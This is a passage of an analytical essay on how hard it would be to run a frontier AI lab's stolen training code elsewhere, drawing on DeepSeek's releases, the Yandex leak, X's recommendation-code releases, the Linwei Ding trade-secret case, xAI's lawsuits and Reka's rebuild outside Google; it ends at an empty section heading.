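DeepSeek's decision to publish libraries instead of its engine suggests that numerical and communication code is easier to separate than orchestration (the code that coordinates jobs and machines), though the list supports this only in part. DeepGEMM, FlashMLA and DeepEP fit the pattern, as does the company's complaint about its cluster management tools. But 3FS and HAI Platform are cluster services, and both are public. HFReduce is communication code but is missing from DeepSeek's index, perhaps only because few outsiders had hardware on which it would be worth using.

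How hard a component is to separate probably depends more on the number and complexity of its connections than on its function. A program can use a file system by opening and saving files, and a scheduler by submitting a job, so both services can have fairly simple interfaces even if they are large and complicated inside. An inference engine has to connect numerical routines, communication, storage and cluster management. A complete training program does the same, so it may be among the hardest parts to separate even if the libraries it calls are easy to publish.

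Even after a lab publishes a service, the programs that use it may still be hard to release or run elsewhere. HAI Platform was already public when DeepSeek named cluster management tools as an obstacle to releasing its engine. The engine may have used other tools, or the company's own version of the platform may have changed since the release. HAI Platform's documented cluster dates from 2021, while several of the February libraries are for newer GPUs. Even if a lab's scheduler were public, a thief would need a version that matched the stolen code or would have to adapt the code.

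### Unpublishable code and unusable code

A company that publishes code usually wants it to work on unfamiliar hardware, for people who can't ask its engineers for help in person. It has to document the code and remove any passwords, licensed software and trade secrets, and users will expect it to fix bugs. A thief only needs the code to run on one cluster and can leave it undocumented and full of temporary repairs. Showing that code is impractical to publish and support therefore falls far short of showing that a determined thief couldn't run it.

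Of DeepSeek's three reasons, only the code's ties to internal infrastructure would clearly apply to a thief, though DeepSeek said that outside deployment would need substantial changes, which implies that an engineer could make them. The modifications DeepSeek made for its own models are a problem for people who want to run other models, but useful to someone who wants to run DeepSeek's. A shortage of staff to maintain a public project wouldn't stop a thief with a private copy, though the thief would have to maintain it themselves.

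Both companies also had commercial reasons to withhold their code, which further weakens their statements as evidence. Google Health hoped to turn its research into a medical product. DeepSeek claimed a profit equal to 545% of costs in its description of its inference system, so competitors would have wanted the engine. DeepSeek's explanation is somewhat more credible than Google's because the company had just published eight repositories, including a storage system that rivals could use. A company looking for an excuse to keep its infrastructure secret would probably not have done that, though DeepSeek could still have chosen to keep the most valuable part.

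Neither Google nor DeepSeek attached a number to its claim. Neither has said how many files call internal services, or reported a trial measuring how long a few engineers without access to its clusters would take to get Google's training code or DeepSeek's engine running. The people who wrote the code are unlikely to be wrong that some of it has hard dependencies on internal systems, so the companies' statements are good evidence of that. They are poor evidence of how long a rebuild would take, because "a large number of dependencies" could describe two weeks of work or a year of it.

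## Yandex and Twitter: company code made public without the systems it ran on

Code from Yandex, the Russian search company, and from Twitter, now X, is public, so anyone can see what is missing from it. Outsiders couldn't inspect the code that Google Health and DeepSeek described. A large collection of Yandex's source code leaked in January 2023. Twitter published part of its recommendation system two months later, and X released newer versions in 2026. Most of this code answers searches, delivers mail or picks posts to show people, and does not train large models, so it is better evidence of what a copied repository lacks than of how a stolen training program would perform on thousands of GPUs.

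### What the Yandex leak contained

On 25 January 2023, somebody posted a link to 44.7 GB of Yandex code on BreachForums, a forum for stolen data. According to Security Affairs, the poster claimed to have obtained the files in July 2022 and said they did not include the company's anti-spam rules. NEWS.am Tech's *About 45 GB of source code stolen from Yandex* (2023) reports that Yandex confirmed the code was genuine but denied that hackers had broken in, blaming a former employee instead. Much of the code came from Arcadia, Yandex's monorepo.

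Arseniy Shestakov, a software engineer who analysed the files, found code for all of Yandex's major services. The list in Candid.Technology's *Yandex source code repository leaked on hacking forum* includes the search engine, maps, mail, taxis, advertising, payments, cloud computing and the voice assistant Alice. Shestakov said he had checked the material with current and former employees. He thought some of the cloud service's infrastructure code was probably missing.

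The leak shows that one insider can take a large part of a company's monorepo. Over an ordinary 100-megabit connection, 44.7 GB takes

44.7 × 8,000 ÷ 100 ≈ 3,600 seconds, or about an hour.

A thief who copied that much of a lab's monorepo would also get many of the internal libraries that its training code imports.

### What the leak lacked

Shestakov found no version history, almost no compiled programs and few trained models. Each omission would cause a different problem for someone trying to run the code.

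The lack of compiled programs is the most direct obstacle. An outsider has to build everything from source, so any missing tool or library stops the work before there is a program to test.

Building and running the code doesn't require its version history, but debugging is slower without it. An outsider can't go back to an older copy when the latest one fails, or look up why an engineer added a strange-looking setting.

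The missing models matter much more to someone copying a product than to someone copying a training program. A search engine that ranks pages with a trained model can't work properly without that model. Training code produces the model, so a thief could train a new one starting from random values, but would need training data to do it.

Grigory Bakunov, a former Yandex executive, reportedly said that building even one service takes many internal tools and special knowledge, because standard build procedures don't work. He knew the company's systems, so this is good evidence that the leaked code had hard dependencies. Like the statements from Google Health and DeepSeek, his statement doesn't show how long an experienced team would need to replace them. He also told BleepingComputer that the leak was political and that the former employee had not tried to sell the code to competitors, according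 to Vumetric's copy of the report. The code therefore went to whoever chose to download it, without any selection for their ability to run it.

According to Techzine, Yandex told reporters that the leaked code differed from the version its services were using. That difference is little help in judging whether the code would run, because an old version of a program can work well if the libraries and services around it are equally old. All the files were dated 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. If somebody copied them from the repository that day, the parts should at least match one another. But given the apparent political motive, the leaker may have set the dates deliberately, in which case they don't show how old each part is.

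It is unclear whether anyone has built or run one of the leaked services. Even if nobody has, that would be weak evidence about whether a state or a rival company could do so, because a hobbyist has little reason to spend months reconstructing a taxi service without drivers or passengers, and a legitimate company that used the code would risk a lawsuit. Analysts still learned a great deal from code they couldn't run. They identified factors that Yandex used to rank search results, and McCrea's *The Yandex Leak* showed how the company used consumer data.

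### What Yandex published afterwards

Yandex later released some of the missing pieces. In March 2023, less than two months after the leak, it published YTsaurus, its platform for storing data across many servers and running computing jobs on that data. It has also published the source code of its build tool as yatool. Yandex had probably been preparing YTsaurus before the leak, since two months is a short time to get such a large system ready for outsiders.

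Suppose one of the leaked programs reads its data from YTsaurus and sends its jobs there. In February 2023, an outsider who wanted to run it would have had to write a substitute for YTsaurus or change the program to use different storage and a different scheduler. By April, they could meet this one of the program's dependencies by downloading, installing and configuring YTsaurus itself, with no change to the program.

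The leaked code would not exactly match the public platform. It was at least eight months older if the poster took it in July 2022, and 13 months older if the file dates are right. Yandex's engineers may have changed how programs interact with YTsaurus in that time. An outsider would still find YTsaurus easier to work with than an unrelated system, because both versions came from the same company and were built for the same kind of program.

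Installing the platform would not supply Yandex's data, server settings or accounts. Leaked programs could still try to connect to machines that exist only on the company's network. Passwords in the code probably wouldn't help either. Shestakov found some API keys, which let one program use another, but ITPro's *Yandex data breach reveals source code littered with racist language* reports that he thought they were probably only for testing.

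A public release also gives a thief documentation and other users to learn from. Someone stuck on a YTsaurus error could ask about it in public without revealing that the program causing it was stolen, but they couldn't safely ask about a private scheduler.

Labs that train large models have made similar releases, such as Meta's communication library and DeepSeek's storage system. But a thief can't choose when a lab releases its software, and the stolen code loses value in the meantime. A well-funded thief would be more likely to start writing replacements at once and drop them if the originals became available.

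### Twitter's 2023 release

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published two repositories with code for many parts of its service, including the system that recommends posts. It said it had excluded code that would compromise users' safety and privacy or its ability to protect the platform from bad actors. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the release also lacked the trained models and the data behind them. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* calls the published code highly redacted and incomplete.

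In the README, the main repository's introductory file, X wrote that most components came with build files for Bazel, the public version of Google's build tool, but that the repository had no top-level BUILD or WORKSPACE file. The WORKSPACE file marks the top of a repository for Bazel and traditionally lists the outside libraries its programs need. Without it, an outsider has instructions for building many individual parts but no complete list of what to download first.

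To write a working WORKSPACE file, an engineer would have to read the other build files, identify each outside library and find versions that work together. Where a build file referred to an internal library that Twitter had not published, the engineer would have to write a substitute or remove the feature that used it.

In September 2025, two and a half years after the release, the README still listed a more complete build and test system as a planned addition. X had little reason to hurry, because its own engineers already had a working build and readers could inspect the recommendation code without one, so the delay doesn't show that the work was difficult.

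### Whether X's newer code runs

In January 2026, X published a newer recommendation system through xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Among its programs, Thunder keeps recent posts in memory, Phoenix predicts how a user will respond to a post, and Home Mixer assembles the feed. Phoenix is a neural network, and xAI adapted its design from Grok-1, a language model whose code was already public.

Two writers looked at different parts of the 15 May 2026 update and reached verdicts that seem to conflict. Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the release could not be built. Ludovico Bessi, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, wrote that the update turned the code into a "runnable system".

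Roberg complained mainly about the code written in the programming language Rust. The repository had no Cargo.toml, the file that lists a program's contents and required libraries for Rust's standard build tool. It also lacked more than 60 named settings and the code that connects the programs to X's other services, which the published files referred to 58 times. One Python file contained an unfinished condition, so Python couldn't parse it. Roberg wrote the post with an AI model, but anyone with the repository could check these specific claims.

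Phoenix was the part of the release that ran. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes a single script that finds and ranks candidate posts, along with a small trained model in an archive of about 3 GB. A user could therefore get predictions without Home Mixer, Thunder or any of X's live services. However, Roberg found that the release did not include the training code.

The repository was 57% Rust and 43% Python. Its central neural network worked, but if none of the Rust code could be built, more than half of the repository failed.

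X went further on 13 August. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), the company said outside researchers with early access had trained and run Phoenix independently. The published code had also grown by a factor of 10 to 15. In remarks to TechCrunch quoted by Slashdot, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people could run the ranker themselves outside the company.

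| Release | What outsiders could run | Important parts still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | No complete build as published | Top-level build files, trained models, user data |
| January 2026 | Separate scripts for finding and ranking posts | A trained model, the advertising code |
| May 2026 | Both steps together, with a small trained model | Rust build files, settings, links to other services, training code |
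| August 2026 | Training and ranking with Phoenix, according to X | Systems that use Grok to predict rule violations |

If X's account is accurate, Phoenix is the closest case here to running a company's training code elsewhere. However, the report gives no model size, hardware or training time, and X may have helped the researchers. The 90 days between the May and August releases also don't show how long a rebuild would take, because X's engineers had the complete system throughout and may have spent much of that time deciding what to publish.

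The August release still lacked parts needed to operate X's feed. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X kept back the systems that use Grok, xAI's language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, also lists as missing the live model's learned weights, the store of who follows whom and the server that retrieves posts. The release was narrower than Musk had promised in July, when he said he would open-source X's whole codebase (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*).

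### How far this carries over to training code

The small Phoenix model from May shows how far this case is from frontier training. It has two layers and represents each item with 256 numbers. A standard layer of that width has about 12 × 256² learned parameters, so the two together have

2 × 12 × 256² ≈ 1.6 million.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, about 250,000 times as many as these layers. Most of the 3 GB archive must therefore be other data, probably the tables that represent users and posts. One ordinary computer can hold a network of this size, so running it doesn't test whether the code can work without a lab's scheduler, fault detection or fast checkpoint storage. X's live model is presumably much larger.

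Product code is harder to move than training code in one respect, because it depends on live data. To assemble a feed while the user waits, X's programs need a constant stream of new posts, the user's history and answers from many other services. Thunder receives its posts through Kafka, public software for passing events between programs. An outsider can easily install Kafka but can't get X's posts from it. A training program can read from files prepared in advance and doesn't need live users. The many missing connections in Yandex's and X's code may therefore overstate how many a training program would have.

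X's releases also lack things that a thief would probably have obtained. Roberg found setting names without their values and emptied text fields, gaps left by preparing the code for publication. Someone who copied X's private repository would get whatever values and connection code it held, although some settings might be stored in a separate system, as Meta's feature switches are. The connection code would then build, but the services it connects to would still be inside X.

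## Linwei Ding: stolen documents about Google's cluster software

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took documents about the services and hardware in Google's AI data centres, but apparently not the training code that runs on them. This is roughly the reverse of what Yandex and X made public, which was code without many of the services it ran on. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit.

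Only Ding's theft convictions still stand. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn them or grant a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his start-up. On 20 August, however, the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn.

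On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, reported as $25,000 in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* and as $2,500 in Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

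### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped GPUs in its data centres run efficiently. From May 2022 to spring 2023, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports a total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The government claimed that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

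The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of how much each category would help a thief who trains on NVIDIA GPUs, a question the court did not consider.

| Category | Subject of the documents | Type | Likely help to a thief with GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parts of Google's TPU chip | Hardware | Little |
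| 2 | TPU chips, machines and systems | Hardware | Little |
| 3 | Software that manages TPUs, connects them and assigns groups of them to jobs | Software | Design ideas |
| 4 | Google's GPU machines and systems | Hardware | Some, for building a cluster |
| 5 | Software that connects GPUs and assigns groups of them to jobs | Software | The most |
| 6 | A chip on Google's own network card | Hardware | Little |
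| 7 | Software for fast networking on that card | Software | Little without the card |

Categories 3 and 5 are closest to the services that training code calls. The indictment also describes a "Cluster Management System" that sets priorities and assigns work to machines across Google's data centres. Borg does essentially the same thing, though the indictment doesn't use that name.

All three software categories consist of design documents, and none of the seven categories includes source code. A design document explains what a program should do and how its parts fit together, but a computer can't run it. Some of the PDFs may contain fragments of code, but an engineer would have to copy them out and then find or write everything they depend on, with less to work from than someone who had taken the repository.

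Copying text by hand also helped Ding avoid detection. A Google investigator testified that the copying removed details such as a document's author and internal folder, which the company's monitoring software used to flag suspicious uploads. A similar method would be less useful for taking a repository, because the build system needs the folder structure.

### What his start-up planned to build

Ding first became chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In early 2023, he and its chairman discussed buying many NVIDIA GPUs and building a supercomputer to train a language model. The Wire China, a magazine that covered the trial, reports that they asked investors for $5 million to $8 million in a presentation with "Cluster Management System" in its title. They met three investment firms in April, and none invested. One firm said it couldn't judge whether the implementation was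 feasible because they hadn't explained it in enough depth.

Ding left Rongshu and ran his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop a cluster management system for training large models. Zhisuan said in a November 2023 document that its staff had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The company planned to sell a version of the cluster services that someone who steals training code would lack.

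The trial reporting doesn't describe a working Zhisuan product. The company sent a demonstration video to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, but prosecutors said the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* states that Zhisuan "developed a software platform", but doesn't say whether anyone used it. The indictment says only that the company proposed to develop one. Zhisuan had signed a cooperation agreement with a university institute and listed several customers, which shows interest in the product but doesn't show that it existed.

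Ding's own statements are poor evidence of what he could build. He told investors that fewer than ten people in the world could build a platform of this size and that he was one of them. Prosecutors say he also set up an email account in a Google vice president's name to give himself a reference.

However, the lack of a product is weak evidence about whether the documents were useful, because Zhisuan had little time to build one. Ding incorporated it in October 2023 and hired two full-time employees. The FBI seized his devices on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. He also had little money. MiraclePlus's standard deal was $300,000 for 7% of a company, which would have bought ten GPUs at an assumed $30,000 each. (MiraclePlus denies having invested, although according to the indictment Ding signed an agreement with a company affiliated with it.) Zhisuan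 is now defunct, according to Ding's lawyers, and the US State Department imposed sanctions on it in October 2026.

### The dispute over what the documents were worth

A trade secret has to be secret, reasonably protected by its owner, and valuable because it is secret. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents met none of these conditions. In their opening arguments, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), they said that Google's patents already disclosed much of the technology and that Google had labelled things confidential that weren't, including a cartoon. They compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle, whose value they said came from the billions of dollars that Google had put into building the whole system.

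The defence also argued that Google hadn't protected the information, saying that more than 160,000 people at the company could open many of the 105 documents. According to the indictment, only employees whose work required it had access. If the defence was right, documents about cluster services may be easier to steal than training code. Far more people submit jobs to a scheduler than write the code for a frontier model, and they all need some explanation of how the scheduler works.

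The jury convicted Ding on every count but seems to have accepted some of these arguments. According to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret* (2026), the jury found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproven, which leaves 15. It isn't clear why the motion's total is 112 when trial reports give 105.

A stolen document's legal status as a trade secret matters less to an engineer than whether it contains something they couldn't have found elsewhere. Engineers can already learn a lot from public patents and from Google's detailed papers on Borg and on how the company handles broken TPUs, so a stolen document saves them time only to the extent that it goes further than these.

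Expert witnesses disagreed about whether the documents could help someone build a system. Steve Novak, testifying for the defence, had read the 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. Prosecutors said in closing that their own experts had testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They said Google's own effort had taken more than ten years and millions of dollars.

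The two claims are more compatible than they sound, because a document can save an engineer months of deciding how a scheduler should handle broken machines and still be far from enough to reproduce Google's scheduler. Each side chose experts who supported its case. The reported testimony includes no estimate of how many months the documents would save. Google's ten years is a poor basis for such an estimate, because a thief training one model would need far less than Google built.

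### How documents can shorten a rebuild

Suppose a team needs four months to design replacements for a scheduler and fault detection, and another eight to write, test and tune them. If stolen documents cut the design work by three quarters, the rebuild takes

4 × 0.25 + 8 = 9 months

instead of 12 (all these figures are invented). Even perfect documents could only bring it down to eight months if they helped with nothing but design. They might also save some testing, for example by recording which approaches Google had tried and abandoned.

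Documents would probably help more if the thief also had the training code. For example, a stolen program might call an internal function to replace a broken machine. The code shows what the program sends and what it does with the answer, but it may not show whether the service tests the new machine before handing it over. An engineer who wrongly assumes that the program does its own testing could write a substitute that supplies untested machines, and the mistake might go unnoticed until one of them failed during a run. A sentence in a design document saying that the service tests each machine could prevent this.

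With both the code and the documents, the engineer could also build only the service features that the training program uses. The code shows which features those are, and the documents explain how they should behave. Ding had only the documents, so he would have had to decide for himself which features his customers' programs needed.

But engineers don't always update documents when they change a program. Documents are also unlikely to cover the unintended library behaviour that some of Google's programs rely on.

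A case from outside AI suggests that documents can greatly speed up design. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, describes people who took thousands of confidential files from Comet and then delivered complete designs and a development plan for XP's new product lines in nine days. These were designs, not finished products, and there is no record of how long they would have taken without the files. According to Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* (2026), the court also vacated the verdict against XP and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury about which side had to prove that the information wasn't readily available.

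Someone could also steal the source code of a cluster service. The Department of Justice earlier charged a developer named Xu with stealing the code of a file system that coordinates work among many servers. His employer sold that file system to customers, so it must have been able to run on their machines. Google's internal services never had to run outside Google, so their source code would probably be harder to use elsewhere.

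Ding had also worked on the software himself, so he knew about it from more than the documents. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge wasn't once a person had left the job. Yet engineers can come to depend on a company's services, much as code does. A recruiter passed on one Chinese company's concern that Google had built most of its infrastructure itself and integrated it so closely that its engineers might adapt poorly elsewhere. This was only one employer's opinion, given while assessing or turning down a candidate, but it suggests that even an insider with documents might have to relearn much of the work on public software.

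### xAI's lawsuits and the difficulty of proving use

xAI's lawsuits are about code. According to Beck Reed Riden, an American law firm, xAI alleges that a former employee named Li uploaded its entire source code base to a personal cloud account. It also alleges that another, Fraiture, copied source code and internal materials to a personal device before joining OpenAI. If the first allegation is true, Li's copy would have been much closer to a stolen frontier repository than Ding's PDFs were. It might even have included the source code of xAI's own cluster services, though not the machines or data they worked with.

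A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret claims against OpenAI. She found that xAI hadn't pleaded facts that connected OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged copying or plausibly suggested that OpenAI had induced it. xAI also hadn't alleged that OpenAI received the material or built it into anything. The court therefore did not decide whether xAI's code would work on another company's cluster. The status of any case against Li himself is unclear.

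Beck Reed Riden argues that xAI would have struggled to prove that its trade secrets had been used even if its claims had survived, partly because AI developers can't fully explain how their own models work. Training code poses a further difficulty because an AI company sells access to a model but keeps the program that trained it. Autodesk, a design-software company, could point to identical bugs in a rival's product because the rival was selling the program itself. Very different training programs can produce similar models, and the finished model wouldn't reveal which scheduler or checkpoint system a company had used.

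The best evidence would be in the accused company's code and engineering records. But a plaintiff usually gets access to those only after persuading a judge that the claim is plausible, and it may need them to do that.

Adapting stolen code to another cluster would also remove some of the evidence. Engineers would have to replace calls to the victim's scheduler, paths to its storage and imports from its monorepo, which most clearly show where the code came from. If they rewrote only the valuable techniques for their own system, almost nothing recognizable might remain. But a leftover import that names another company's internal library would be hard to explain innocently.

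Courts sometimes infer that a company used stolen code from how quickly it developed its product. In 2019, the self-driving company WeRide won a preliminary injunction against AllRide, a competitor that WeRide's former chief executive had allegedly founded with copied source code. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said that independent development would have been impossible in that time. It would be harder to infer this about a frontier lab that stole training code, because the lab would already be releasing better models regularly. If it needed a year to adapt the code, the delay would make any resulting improvements even harder to distinguish from ordinary research progress.

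AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, and the expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. If AllRide used the code, it apparently fitted its hardware to the software. Someone who stole AI training code and had enough money could do the same by buying the GPUs and network equipment the code was written for, which would leave less code to adapt. But a preliminary injunction isn't a final finding that AllRide used WeRide's code, and software for one car doesn't have to coordinate thousands of machines.

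The criminal case against Ding didn't settle whether the documents were usable, because prosecutors didn't have to show that he had built anything with them. They had to show that he stole trade secrets and intended somebody other than Google to benefit economically. They offered no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, and his lawyers told the jury that he "never used them".

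No public record appears to show a frontier lab's stolen training code running on another organization's cluster. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because anyone who did it would have strong reason to hide it, and the lab that lost the code would have few ways to find out.

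## Reka: former Google researchers start again without Google's systems

Researchers who leave a lab lose access to its code and cluster services, though they keep their experience. Yi Tay left Google around the beginning of April 2023 to co-found Reka, a start-up that trains models to process text, images, video and audio. He had spent just over three years at Google and was one of several co-leads on PaLM 2, a major language model. Tay's *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, published by early March 2024, describes how he and his colleagues learned to train models without Google's systems.

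At Google, Tay worked mostly with Borg, Colossus and the experiment launcher XManager. He could access everything from anywhere and never had to set up a new environment on another cluster. He once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and the job never failed. He thought the same job on GPUs outside Google would have failed within days, but he couldn't tell whether TPUs were more reliable or Google's infrastructure and hardware staff had shielded him from TPU failures. Although he was an expert in training large models, he had rarely needed to know how the underlying services worked.

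### Launching a job without Borg

XManager is a hard dependency that an engineer can remove quickly. To use it, a researcher writes a short Python script that names the training program, the settings to try and the place to run it. In *XManager*, a Google talk for outsiders, Chen (2022) shows two nearly identical scripts that launch the same training program. One imports its launch functions from `xm_google` and sends the job to Borg, while the other imports them from `xm_local` and sends the job to Vertex, a service that anyone can rent from Google.

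A stolen script of the first kind would fail at its first import of `xm_google`, and a thief could fix it by changing a few lines. But the public version of XManager does less than a lab needs. According to Chen, it doesn't store measurements, track the status of jobs or queue them for shared machines, so users need other tools for these functions. A script for a frontier run might also use private features that have no public equivalent.

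### The clusters Reka rented

Reka rented GPUs from several companies. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a peak of about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 older A100s across up to six clusters. The company trained Edge (7 billion parameters) and Flash (21 billion) on several hundred H100s over several weeks. It has not disclosed the size of Core, its largest model.

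Some clusters had only minor problems, while others failed every few hours because of bad cables, broken GPUs or other faults. Clusters from the same company could differ greatly. On some with reliable machines, the file system was so slow that checkpoint saves timed out. On others, training slowed whenever a colleague copied a lot of data to another cluster. Some providers accidentally deleted checkpoints. Tay found that nearly every cluster needed its own fixes, and that he couldn't judge a cluster's quality before renting it.

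Ormazabal and colleagues published failure rates for four providers. The last column of the table uses these rates to estimate how much training time is lost with each provider. It applies the formula used earlier for Llama 3, with half an hour to save a checkpoint and an hour to recover from a failure. The half hour is Tay's rough guess for a 20-billion-parameter model on a slow file system, and the hour is an assumption.

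| Provider | Chips in use | Machine failures per week | Average time between failures | Estimated effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at first | 2,000 | 20 or more | 8.4 hours or less | 61% or less |
| A, later | 2,000 | 3 | 56 hours | 86% |
| B, throughout | 300 | 0.2 | 35 days | 96% |
| C, at first | 100 | 30 or more | 5.6 hours or less | 53% or less |
| C, later | 100 or 300 | 3 | 56 hours | 86% |
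| D | 300 | 2 | 84 hours | 88% |

Even with only 100 chips, Provider C's cluster would at first have wasted about half its time. Better software could have recovered most of that. If checkpoints took half a minute to save and recoveries took five minutes, the same formula gives 93% useful time at 30 failures a week. Fast checkpoints and automatic restarts therefore help a team on bad hardware a great deal, even on a cluster far too small for a frontier run.

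Rented machines were sometimes as reliable as a large company's own. After its early troubles, provider A's cluster had 1.5 failures per 1,000 chips a week, compared with 3.3 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 chips a week in Meta's Llama 3 run. Meta's count includes software bugs, so the comparison slightly favours provider A. Someone who rents GPUs to run stolen code might get a cluster like provider A's or like provider C's, and might have to try several.

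The early phase mattered so much because the first customer to run large training jobs on a cluster has to find its broken machines. Reka's engineers removed bad machines, sent them back for repair and repeated this until the cluster became stable. Providers often delivered an order in small batches, and new machines could make the cluster unstable again for days or weeks. Ormazabal and colleagues found that clusters were more stable if earlier customers had used them for distributed training.

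### What the team built

Tay lists monitoring tools, efficient checkpointing, a custom file system and workflows for handling several clusters. These used the chips more efficiently and reduced downtime, though he doesn't say by how much. The file system appears to have been Ceph, public software for distributed storage. Ormazabal and colleagues say Ceph made reading and writing data much faster but took work to maintain. Reka installed and adapted it instead of writing a replacement for Colossus.

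The team never built an equivalent of Borg. Tay wanted a system that could send jobs to whichever cluster suited them, but thought a small new company couldn't build one at the start. Moving terabytes of training data between clusters was also slow, and keeping a copy on each was too expensive at very large scales. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, he said Reka used Kubernetes for some of its work but hadn't had time to build a good system for running experiments on it.

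People did some of the work that Reka had not yet automated. Tay described rosters of engineers who watched over jobs, and researchers who got up at 4 a.m. to restart one. This was exhausting, but it let the company train its models before it had automated everything, so full orchestration across clusters was a soft dependency for Reka. At Llama 3's failure rate, a few engineers watching constantly would be a much poorer substitute for it.

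The team also saved checkpoints more often when a cluster was unstable, and Tay considered a 1% or 2% slowdown from this acceptable. Saving too often could overload the file system or fill it up, particularly with very large models. A checkpoint interval found in stolen code would suit only the lab's own cluster, as would ByteDance's alarm thresholds.

### Why Reka chose PyTorch over Google's code

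Reka chose PyTorch, although it could legally have started with some of Google's own training code. T5X, a framework for training language models, and Mesh TensorFlow, an older library for splitting a model across chips, were both public. Google researchers had used T5X's libraries to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Tay called T5X and Mesh TensorFlow his favourite codebase of all time.

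Tay said Reka chose PyTorch over Google's code because the Google code had less support outside the company, was "kind of deprecated", and would have been hard to use for colleagues who hadn't worked at Google. PyTorch was popular and seemed stable, and most of the team could work with it. In the Latent Space interview, he added that Reka was already training on GPUs when it considered TPUs, that TPUs were hard to get, and that T5X had by then been deprecated for about nine months.

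T5X's documentation supports much of this. The recommended setup in Google Research's *T5X* uses XManager to launch jobs on Vertex and stores data in Google's cloud. T5X can also run on GPUs, including clusters managed by Slurm, but the instructions refer GPU users to an updated version from NVIDIA. They also state that T5X is not an officially supported Google product. On another page, Google Research describes T5X as community-supported since about 2023 and recommends two other libraries for critical work. Its links to them begin with "go/", a form that Google uses on its internal network, so outsiders can't open them. The owner of the *Mesh TensorFlow* repository archived it in January 2025.

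Tay could legally use Google code that he knew well, but he judged that it wasn't the best starting point. He wrote that he wasn't completely sure how stable or easy to use a Google codebase would be outside the company, and guessed that it would have been "pretty nasty". He told Latent Space that he had never run a TPU job outside Google. He didn't try running the code elsewhere, so his choice is only evidence of how difficult an experienced researcher expected it to be.

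A thief would also face a different choice. Most of what T5X offered was available in public alternatives, but a stolen frontier repository would presumably contain techniques that no public framework has, so a thief would have more reason to put up with unfamiliar tools and missing services. The thief could still start with PyTorch, as Reka did, and copy over only the valuable techniques.

Starting with public code caused its own problems. Tay had used TPUs throughout his work on large language models at Google, and CUDA and NCCL were "the most alien thing" to him. For the first few months, he struggled with common public tools for installing packages, tracking changes to code and building containers. With some public codebases, he also had to write a converter to change how a model was split across chips, which Google's code had done automatically. Automatic conversion helps anyone who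 moves a half-trained model to a cluster of a different size. A thief who abandoned a lab's program for a public framework could lose features like this without realizing that the lab had built them.

Support outside Google for its hardware and software has improved since Reka made its choice. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the open lab Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with JAX on TPUs, usually with one person keeping the run going. Marin, which partnered with Google, credits good tools and a stable platform. Reka could not count on either in 2023.

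### How long it took

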